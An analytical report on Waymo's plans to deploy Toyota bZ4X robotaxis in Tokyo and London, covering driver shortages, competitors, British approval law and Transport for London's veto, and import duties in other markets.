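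Japan's government probably wants to see the country's first robotaxis by 2027, according to Mai Niizoe, a researcher in Tokyo quoted in Malay Mail's (2026) summary of another news report. The same article attributes the country's slow start to strict regulation and to conservative attitudes in companies and government. Automotive World's *TIER IV and Newmo partner on made-in-Japan robotaxi service* mentions an official goal of having autonomous vehicles in over 100 locations by 2027. That goal is a weak guide to how many robotaxis Japan will allow, because a village shuttle bus counts toward it as much as a fleet in Tokyo does.

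### Too few taxi drivers

Japanese taxi companies employed about 290,000 drivers in 2019 and about 230,000 in 2023. Many older drivers left during the pandemic and did not return, and the average driver is around 60. Hiring has improved since then, especially in Tokyo, but the industry will have to replace many drivers as they retire. Demand has meanwhile grown with tourism. Unseen Japan's *Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit Tokyo Streets on a Test Run in 2025* reported that taxis in cities such as Tokyo often had no spare capacity at peak times.

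Waymo's first 100 cars will hardly affect the driver shortage. If each car ran day and night and did the work of two or three drivers, they would replace 200 to 300 people, at most half a percent of the 60,000 drivers the industry lost. Robotaxis also need staff to clean, charge and supervise them. The cars may be most useful after midnight, when the subway has closed and fewer people want to work.

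The driver shortage also helps Waymo politically, because it gives taxi companies that might have fought the plan a reason to support it. One of the plan's main supporters is Ichiro Kawanabe, the chairman of GO and a director of Nihon Kotsu, who also headed the national taxi association in April 2025. Both companies present robotaxis as a way to cope with the shortage while keeping their human-driven cabs. Drivers may be less welcoming if the fleet grows from 100 cars to several thousand.

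### What the bZ4X adds

The best-documented advantage is that Waymo can still order the Toyota. Waymo is known to have 25 I-PACEs in Tokyo and could ship another 75 from America to complete the planned fleet, but a larger Japanese service needs a model still in production.

Two features of the bZ4X suit Japan in particular. The steering wheel is on the right, which helps while a Nihon Kotsu driver is supervising but makes no difference once there is no driver. The automatic doors will also feel familiar, because the driver of a Japanese taxi normally opens and closes the passenger's rear door with a lever. Many customers therefore aren't used to closing it themselves, as they would have to on an I-PACE.

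The bZ4X is plausibly easier to service in Japan. Toyota has thousands of dealerships there, and the car's windshields, bumpers and suspension parts should be easy to get. Nihon Kotsu's mechanics also know Toyotas, but the usual Tokyo cab is a hybrid that runs on liquefied petroleum gas, so only some of their experience applies to an electric SUV. Waymo will still have to supply the lidars and computers.

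A Japanese car may be somewhat easier to get approved. The law gives no preference to domestic models, but Toyota knows the ministry's tests well and can answer questions about its own brakes and steering directly. It can't do the same for the Waymo Driver, which regulators are likely to examine most closely. Japan charges no import duty on cars, so building the bZ4X there saves none, unlike assembling the Ioniq 5 in Georgia.

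Toyota's good name may also reassure nervous passengers, though neither company has published a survey that would show it.

Waymo had official support in Japan well before the Toyota. In October 2025 Japan's then transport minister, Hiromasa Nakano, rode in a driverless Waymo in San Francisco and said he looked forward to seeing the service in Tokyo, according to Waymo (2025). On the same visit he looked at the van now called the Ojai, so his interest evidently didn't depend on a Japanese car. He left office later that month, and his praise was not formal approval. East Japan Railway, the main rail operator around Tokyo, hosted Waymo's first event in the city in April 2025. Its president said the company was exploring links between services such as its Suica travel card and other transport. A car from Toyota City may strengthen this support, especially in the ministries that look after Japanese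 industry.

Because each model needs separate approval, Waymo could avoid one review by waiting to launch with the bZ4X. But it would then have to validate its system in a new car and a new country at the same time, and any delay to the Toyota would delay the whole service. Waymo still seems more likely to launch with the I-PACE, because Toyota probably wouldn't have limited its claim of a "first" to domestically built cars if it expected the bZ4X to be Japan's first robotaxi of any kind.

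### The competition

Waymo's closest rival in Tokyo is probably Wayve, a British driving-software company that plans a trial there with Uber and Nissan. News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* reported in September that the trial would begin by the end of 2026. Wayve's cars in London still carry a safety driver. If its Tokyo cars do too, Wayve could carry passengers there before Waymo does, but Waymo could still be the first to carry them without anyone at the wheel.

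Toyota has invested in Nuro, an American company that began testing a handful of cars in Tokyo in the spring of 2026. Autofile reported that Nuro had not chosen a carmaker or operator for Japan and might use its system for more than passenger rides. Toyota also co-founded Monet Technologies, which has run small trials, so Toyota has a stake in several of the companies that may compete with Waymo.

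Japan has a domestic competitor in Tier IV, which develops open-source driving software. Payne (2025) reported in *TIER IV, Newmo made-in-Japan robotaxis* that Tier IV had partnered with Newmo, a Japanese transport start-up, to bring robotaxis to market. Tier IV tested self-driving JPN Taxis in Shinjuku as early as 2020 with the company that now runs GO.

| Companies | Car | Plan in Japan |
|---|---|---|
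| Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO | I-PACE in testing, bZ4X to follow | Driverless public rides in Tokyo in 2027 |
| Wayve, Uber and Nissan | A Nissan | Trial in Tokyo by the end of 2026 |
| Nissan | Serena minivan in trials | Service from the fiscal year that starts in April 2027 |
| Nuro | | Testing in Tokyo, no launch date |
| Tier IV and Newmo | JPN Taxi in Tier IV's earlier tests | Partnership since July 2025, no launch date |
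| Honda, GM and Cruise | Cruise Origin | Early 2026, abandoned |

Honda once seemed likely to be the first to open a driverless service in Tokyo. In 2023 it planned with General Motors and Cruise to start in the city center in early 2026 with dozens of Cruise's Origin shuttles, and to grow to 500. GM dropped both the Origin and Cruise's robotaxi business in 2024, and Malay Mail reported in January 2026 that this had left Honda without a firm plan.

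Honda had depended on GM for both the vehicle and the driving system, so it lost them together. Waymo owns its driving system and already has cars in Tokyo. If Toyota withdrew, Waymo could still start service with I-PACEs, but it would need another car before the fleet could grow very far.

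## Can the bZ4X carry Waymo into the United Kingdom and other countries?

Waymo could use the bZ4X in Britain, but probably not to launch its service there. It is testing Jaguar I-PACEs in London and had not applied for a driverless permit by mid-October 2026. It can expect the Toyota in 2028 at the earliest. The car should suit Britain well because it is right-hand drive and may be imported duty-free. But the number of robotaxis in London depends more on the government and Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport authority, than on any carmaker.

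### Waymo's first year in London

In October 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it intended to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. Moove, which already looked after some of Waymo's American cars, would manage the fleet. Waymo chose the I-PACE and emphasized that the car's maker, Jaguar Land Rover, is British. Waymo also had engineers working on closed-loop simulation in London and Oxford, its first engineering centers outside the United States.

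In January 2026 Waymo gave more precise dates. It planned a pilot service for April and rides for the public as early as September, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). It missed both:

| Date in 2026 | Waymo's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | Pilot service | The software began driving, with specialists behind the wheel |
| September | Rides for the public | Waymo published a policy document, its "Vision for London" |
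| Mid-October | | Waymo had not yet applied for a driverless permit |

Waymo (2026) described how, before April, people had driven the cars tens of thousands of miles around London and engineers had used the recordings to build a simulated London for training. Waymo had reached the same stage in Tokyo by March, so testing is about equally advanced in the two cities. But Waymo has a target year for launching in Tokyo and no longer has one for London. On its London page, it says only that it will open "as soon as we can" and that it isn't yet offering commercial rides.

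Waymo lists 19 of London's 32 boroughs, plus the City of London, in its test area and says its cars typically run day and night. It says Londoners want to ride to the city's airports. The list includes Newham, where London City Airport is, but not Hillingdon, which contains Heathrow. The usual route to Heathrow from central London is the M4 motorway, but Waymo has suspended driverless freeway trips in America. Robinson (2026), in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, asked what that means for Britain. A similar suspension in Britain would matter little for trips within central London, which has hardly any motorways, but a Heathrow service would be slow without the M4.

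The London cars have their steering wheels on the left because Waymo built them for its American fleet. This doesn't affect the Driver, but it could be awkward for passengers. Waymo doesn't let riders sit in the driver's seat, so they can use only the right front seat, whose door opens toward traffic when the car stops at the curb. In a right-hand-drive bZ4X, the front passenger door would open onto the sidewalk.

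### How Britain approves a car with no driver

Britain's main law on self-driving cars is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but the government plans to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027. The act assigns to companies the duties that would normally fall on a driver, as the government explains in *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), its guide for local authorities:

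| Role under the act | Main duty | Likely company in a Waymo service |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Keep the driving system up to the legal standard | Waymo |
| No-user-in-charge operator | Detect and deal with problems on trips with nobody in the driver's seat | Waymo, perhaps with Moove |
| Permit holder | Run the passenger service, including accessibility and passengers' safety | Waymo |

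A carmaker may also take the first role, but Toyota supplies none of the driving software, so Waymo is the obvious candidate. Passengers are not responsible for how the car drives.

In June 2025 the government decided to allow small passenger services before the full act takes effect, and Waymo wants to use this route. Companies have been able to apply since May 15, 2026, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from a transport official to the London Assembly. Fortune (2025) reported that a larger rollout would have to wait for the full act.

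The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out the approvals a robotaxi needs during this early period:

| Approval | Who issues it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Vehicle Certification Agency | Whether the car meets technical rules |
| Special order | Vehicle Certification Agency | Exemptions, such as from the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended |
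| Listing as self-driving | Transport secretary | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it |
| Passenger permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, with local consent | Whether the company may run the service |

The ordinary bZ4X already has approval for sale in Britain, but Toyota's changes for the robotaxi will need further checks. The department mentions multi-stage approval, which suits a vehicle that one company builds and another completes. Toyota plans to build and complete the robotaxi at Takaoka, so it may be able to get one approval for the finished car. Waymo could have a few test cars inspected individually, but approving hundreds that way would be slow.

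Britain's current rules favor Waymo's decision to keep the steering wheel and pedals. The department expects that vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval until the government rewrites the technical regulations. That would probably rule out a vehicle like Zoox's for now.

The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a standard similar to the one Waymo uses in its own collision tests. The department also limits remote staff to giving advice, as Waymo says it already does. Waymo would have to disclose where those staff are, show that the connection is fast and reliable enough, and report certain incidents within 24 hours of learning about them.

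An application has to name the vehicles' make and model and describe how the company has modified them. If Waymo gets approval for the I-PACE, it will need a separate assessment of the bZ4X, though the inspectors would already know much of the software and the operating plan.

### Transport for London's veto

The national government issues the permit, but it can't do so for a taxi-like service without the consent of each local authority that licenses taxis in the area. Throughout London, that authority is TfL. When the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency asks for consent, TfL has six weeks to answer. If it doesn't answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. If it refuses with written reasons, the application ends, and the act provides no specific right of appeal.

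These rules give Waymo a good reason not to rush. Applying now could eventually force TfL to decide, but if TfL refused, Waymo would have to start again. According to Wright's *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (2026), TfL is drafting guidance for applicants but has not said when it will publish it. Waymo will probably want to read that guidance before it applies.

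TfL cannot formally attach conditions to its consent. Its strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the London Assembly that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". But TfL can still bargain before it consents. For example, Waymo could agree to write a maximum fleet size into its application, and the national agency could then make that limit a condition of the permit. Wright says it is unclear how enforceable such promises would be.

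A permit for London would not cover the rest of the United Kingdom. The Scottish and Welsh governments decide on taxi-like services in their own countries. Gatwick, Luton and Stansted airports lie outside London, so trips there would need consent from other English authorities. The UK government doesn't expect services to cross such boundaries during the early pilots. Toyota names the United Kingdom as a future market for the bZ4X, but for the first few years that probably means London.

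### The objections in London

London's authorities were cautious from the start. In April 2026 TfL warned that no existing automated vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying paying passengers, according to Stonham's *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (2026). That month Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, called the opportunities "unproven", OnLondon reported in *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*.

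The most detailed criticism comes from the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor. In October its transport committee concluded that it had not heard enough evidence that London should welcome these services. The committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers safety, traffic, disabled passengers, the emergency services and drivers' jobs.

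The committee doubts that Waymo's American safety results will carry over to London's complicated streets. It also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when robotaxis arrived there and questioned the companies' claims. The insurers' institute that independently studied Waymo's crashes did find large reductions, so the committee has better grounds to doubt the size of the benefit in London than to doubt that there would be one. Waymo has no driverless miles in Britain with which to test this.

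The committee has a stronger case on traffic. Almost half the miles Waymo's cars drive in California are now empty, and London's streets have much less room for empty cars. Waymo argues in its Vision for London that central control of its fleet can mean fewer empty miles. The committee wants TfL to make companies report their empty miles, which would at least test that argument.

Accessibility is the objection most relevant to the choice of car. Every London black cab must be able to carry a passenger in a wheelchair, but the committee found that none of the automated cars on trial can. The bZ4X is unlikely to change this, since Toyota has not advertised a ramp or space for an occupied wheelchair. Waymo would need another vehicle for these passengers.

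Other disabled people could gain more. Waymo says about 60 percent of British guide-dog owners report that ride-hailing drivers have refused them. Driverless cars would avoid these refusals. Waymo has recruited ten groups, including the Royal National Institute of Blind People and Age UK, to advise on its London service and test its features.

Private hire drivers, who work for companies such as Uber, told the committee they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. The committee wants TfL to seek funding and a fair transition for them, and the union GMB London supported them in *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*. The threat depends on fleet size. Uber's app alone has about 45,000 licensed drivers in London. At two or three drivers per robotaxi, as in the Tokyo estimate, 100 cars would replace less than 1 percent of them, but 5,000 cars would replace 10,000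 to 15,000.

Public opinion gives politicians little reason to approve robotaxis quickly. In a YouGov survey for the London Assembly, 42 percent of Londoners opposed robotaxis and 29 percent supported them. The Assembly reported that 41 percent were worried about road danger and 39 percent about technical failure. Opposition could soften once people have used the service, but London has to approve it first.

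It is harder to say who caused the delay. Kersley (2026) notes in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* that anonymous sources had blamed TfL for not producing its guidelines. Kersley's own reporting pointed to disputes within TfL, limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall. Wright adds that Andy Burnham's government seems less comfortable with the pace than Keir Starmer's was. Waymo was also behind its own schedule, since its software began driving in London only in the month the company had planned to launch a pilot service.

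### Who will control the fleet size?

The committee wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw the permits and cap the number of robotaxis once the full act takes effect in 2027. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wants more power over robotaxis. A cap could matter more to Waymo than the number of cars Toyota can build. If London allowed each company 500 robotaxis, for example, Waymo couldn't run 1,000 bZ4Xs there.

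Connick wrote in June that the government had no plans to change TfL's role, because a national agency could apply the same safety standards everywhere and build the necessary expertise. The Law Commissions, the public bodies whose review led to the act, had given the same reasons. Wright expects the case for local control to appeal to Burnham, who favors giving cities more power.

TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, said companies could use driverless vehicles without TfL's approval for purposes other than carrying taxi passengers, such as delivering shopping or food, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. Waymo could in principle gain driverless experience in London this way, but it would still need TfL's consent to run a taxi service.

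### Wayve and Uber

Wayve, the British company that is also preparing a trial in Tokyo, is Waymo's chief rival in London. It began carrying Uber's customers there on September 3 in Ford Mustang Mach-E electric SUVs. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that Uber may match riders who request certain ordinary trips with one of these cars at no extra cost, and that riders can ask for a conventional car instead.

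Each car has a driver ready to take over, so the headline's "robotaxi" overstates its autonomy. TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which by law need a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The approval is limited to 15 vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Kersley counted 12 at the launch.

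Wayve and Uber need the same permit and consent as Waymo to remove the drivers. Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, said the approval process was "still playing out", according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). China's Baidu is also preparing a London service, with Freenow, a taxi app owned by the American ride-hailing company Lyft. None of the three groups had submitted a formal application by October 15.

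| Companies | Car in London | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Moove | Jaguar I-PACE | Testing with specialists, no public rides |
| Wayve and Uber | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Public rides with a driver at the wheel |
| Baidu and Freenow | | Preparing a service |

Wayve's small service gives it experience with London passengers and pickup points, and Uber gives it access to many customers. Waymo's advantage is its record of driverless service, which Wayve lacks. TfL might find that record useful even if it doubts the exact safety figures, because it can ask American cities how Waymo's cars behave around fire engines and at crowded curbs.

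Wayve also installs its system in other companies' cars, including Ford's in London and Nissan's in Tokyo, so buying from several carmakers gives Waymo no particular advantage over Wayve. A right-hand-drive model with factory-installed equipment could give Waymo an advantage if Toyota delivers it before Wayve's partners offer something similar.

### When the bZ4X could reach London

At the earliest, the bZ4X would reach London in 2028, after the full act is due to take effect. Toyota's timetable and the government's fit together like this:

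| Period | British rules | Waymo's probable cars in London |
|---|---|---|
| Until the second half of 2027 | Early permits for small services | I-PACE |
| From the second half of 2027 | Full act, if the government keeps to its timetable | I-PACE |
| 2028 or later | Full act | I-PACE, then the bZ4X |

The bZ4X may still be only a test car in 2028, since at the Ojai's pace it would not be ready for the general public until around 2029. Waymo could run some of the London tests alongside those in Japan, and its experience with the I-PACE in London should help. Any serious problem in Japan would probably delay the bZ4X in both countries.

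Waymo therefore has to choose between opening in London with other cars and waiting for the Toyota. Opening sooner makes more sense. Waymo has already tested the I-PACE, and a small pilot might need only 100 or 200 cars, which it could take from its American fleet as Ojais replace them there. Waiting would also give Wayve a chance to remove its drivers first.

One benefit of the later date is that Waymo can take the bZ4X directly through the permanent approval system if the full act is in force by then. The I-PACE would first need a listing under the temporary arrangements and later an authorization under the permanent system. If the act is delayed, Waymo could still try to get the bZ4X into a pilot.

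### Why the Toyota suits Britain

Toyota has sold a right-hand-drive bZ4X in Britain since 2022. Its British dealers already repair the car and can get windshields, doors and bumpers for it. Waymo can't count on getting these parts indefinitely for the I-PACE, which has been discontinued. Right-hand drive will also help British specialists during testing.

The bZ4X could enter Britain duty-free if it qualifies as Japanese, but that is not certain. Britain normally charges a 10 percent duty on imported cars. Under its trade agreement with Japan, in force since January 2021, the rate for Japanese cars fell in yearly steps to zero in February 2026. To count as Japanese, a car can contain foreign parts worth no more than about 45 percent of its factory price.

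An ordinary bZ4X can meet that test more easily than a robotaxi, because Waymo's sensors and computers may come from outside Japan. If the base car costs $40,000 and Waymo's equipment costs $25,000 (the outside estimate for the Ojai), the finished car is worth $65,000 and could contain up to $29,250 in foreign parts. If all of Waymo's equipment were foreign, that would leave $4,250 for foreign parts in the car itself, about a tenth of its price. Imported battery cells alone could cost more than that.

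If the robotaxi failed the test, the 10 percent duty would be $6,500. Waymo could avoid most of it by importing ordinary bZ4Xs and fitting its equipment in Britain, but it would lose the benefit of doing everything at Takaoka. Over 44,000 trips, the earlier estimate for an Ojai's working life, the duty comes to about 15 cents a trip, which is probably too little to justify a British integration plant.

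Waymo's other current models could also work in Britain:

| Vehicle | British duty | Steering wheel | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojai from China | 10%, about $3,800 | Left on Waymo's version | Zeekr has announced no right-hand-drive version for Waymo |
| Ioniq 5 from Georgia | 10%, about $5,000 | Left on Waymo's version | Hyundai builds Waymo's cars for American roads |
| Ioniq 5 from South Korea | None, if it counts as Korean | Right on British cars | Hyundai has announced no Waymo version from Korea |
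| bZ4X from Japan | None, or about $6,500 if it contains too many foreign parts | Right | Waymo has not yet validated it |

Despite its troubles in America, the Ojai is a serious alternative to the bZ4X in Britain. British duty on a $38,000 van would be less than a tenth of the duty Waymo pays in the United States, and the Ojai's low floor and sliding doors would suit a city taxi. Hyundai could match most of the Toyota's advantages if it built robotaxis in South Korea, since it already sells the Ioniq 5 with right-hand drive in Britain. Toyota is ahead because it has already announced a car for this market.

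### Markets beyond Britain and Japan

Waymo itself has announced plans for London and Tokyo, and it is preparing services in Toronto and Madrid. The evidence for Germany comes from the press, where Herger writes of a Waymo fleet for Munich and speculates that BMW might supply the cars. A mention in the press is much weaker evidence than a local partner or cars on the road. Toyota has named only Japan and the United Kingdom as countries for the bZ4X.

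Import duties would favor a Japanese car in all of these places. The table shows the duties in spring 2026 on electric cars that meet each trade agreement's rules. Spain and Germany charge the same rates because the European Union sets them. The table also includes Singapore, another possible market where people drive on the left.

| Market | Side of the road | From China | From Japan | From South Korea | From the United States |
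|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Left | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Canada | Right | 6.1% within a yearly quota, 106.1% above it | 0% | 0% | Up to 25% or more, depending on content |
| Singapore | Left | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spain and Germany | Right | 28.8% for Geely's cars | 0% | 0% | 10%, with a cut to zero planned |

Singapore also charges the same 20 percent excise tax on cars from every country. The Canadian and European rates on Chinese and American cars have changed with trade disputes and could change again.

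In Toronto, these duties could make the bZ4X cheaper than the Ioniq 5, which Waymo might more naturally send because it can come from much closer, in Georgia. A 25 percent duty on a $50,000 Ioniq 5 would be $12,500, though Hyundai could avoid that by shipping from South Korea. Waymo could also use Ojais, paying about $2,300 in duty on each if they fit within Canada's quota for Chinese electric cars. Toyota would have to build a left-hand-drive robotaxi for Canada, Spain and Germany. It already makes ordinary left-hand-drive bZ4Xs, but the version it has shown with Waymo's equipment is for Japan.

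The rules on driverless cars differ more than the duties do:

| Market | Evidence of a Waymo service | Main limits on driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Waymo is preparing for Toronto | Provinces decide. Ontario allows driverless testing in a pilot program, while British Columbia bans the use of Level 3 to 5 systems |
| Singapore | | The transport authority approves trials case by case, after tests of the vehicle |
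| Spain | Waymo is preparing for Madrid | A national testing program, in stages, plus EU vehicle approval |
| Germany | Press report about Munich | National law allows Level 4 in approved areas, under remote technical supervision |

Germany has the most settled law of the four. Its 2021 legislation created a permanent legal route for Level 4 vehicles, but a company needs approval for both the vehicle and the area where it will drive. Spain launched a testing program in 2025 that lets companies move from supervised tests toward driverless ones, but they do not yet have the same legal basis as in Germany for a large commercial service.

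Approval rules could give Waymo a reason to use more than one model in the European Union. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles relied on small-series approval, which allows 1,500 cars of each type a year. The European Commission has been working to relax that limit. While it applies, Waymo could add at most 1,500 bZ4Xs a year across the EU, even if Toyota were willing to build more. A second approved model would double the number of cars Waymo could add.
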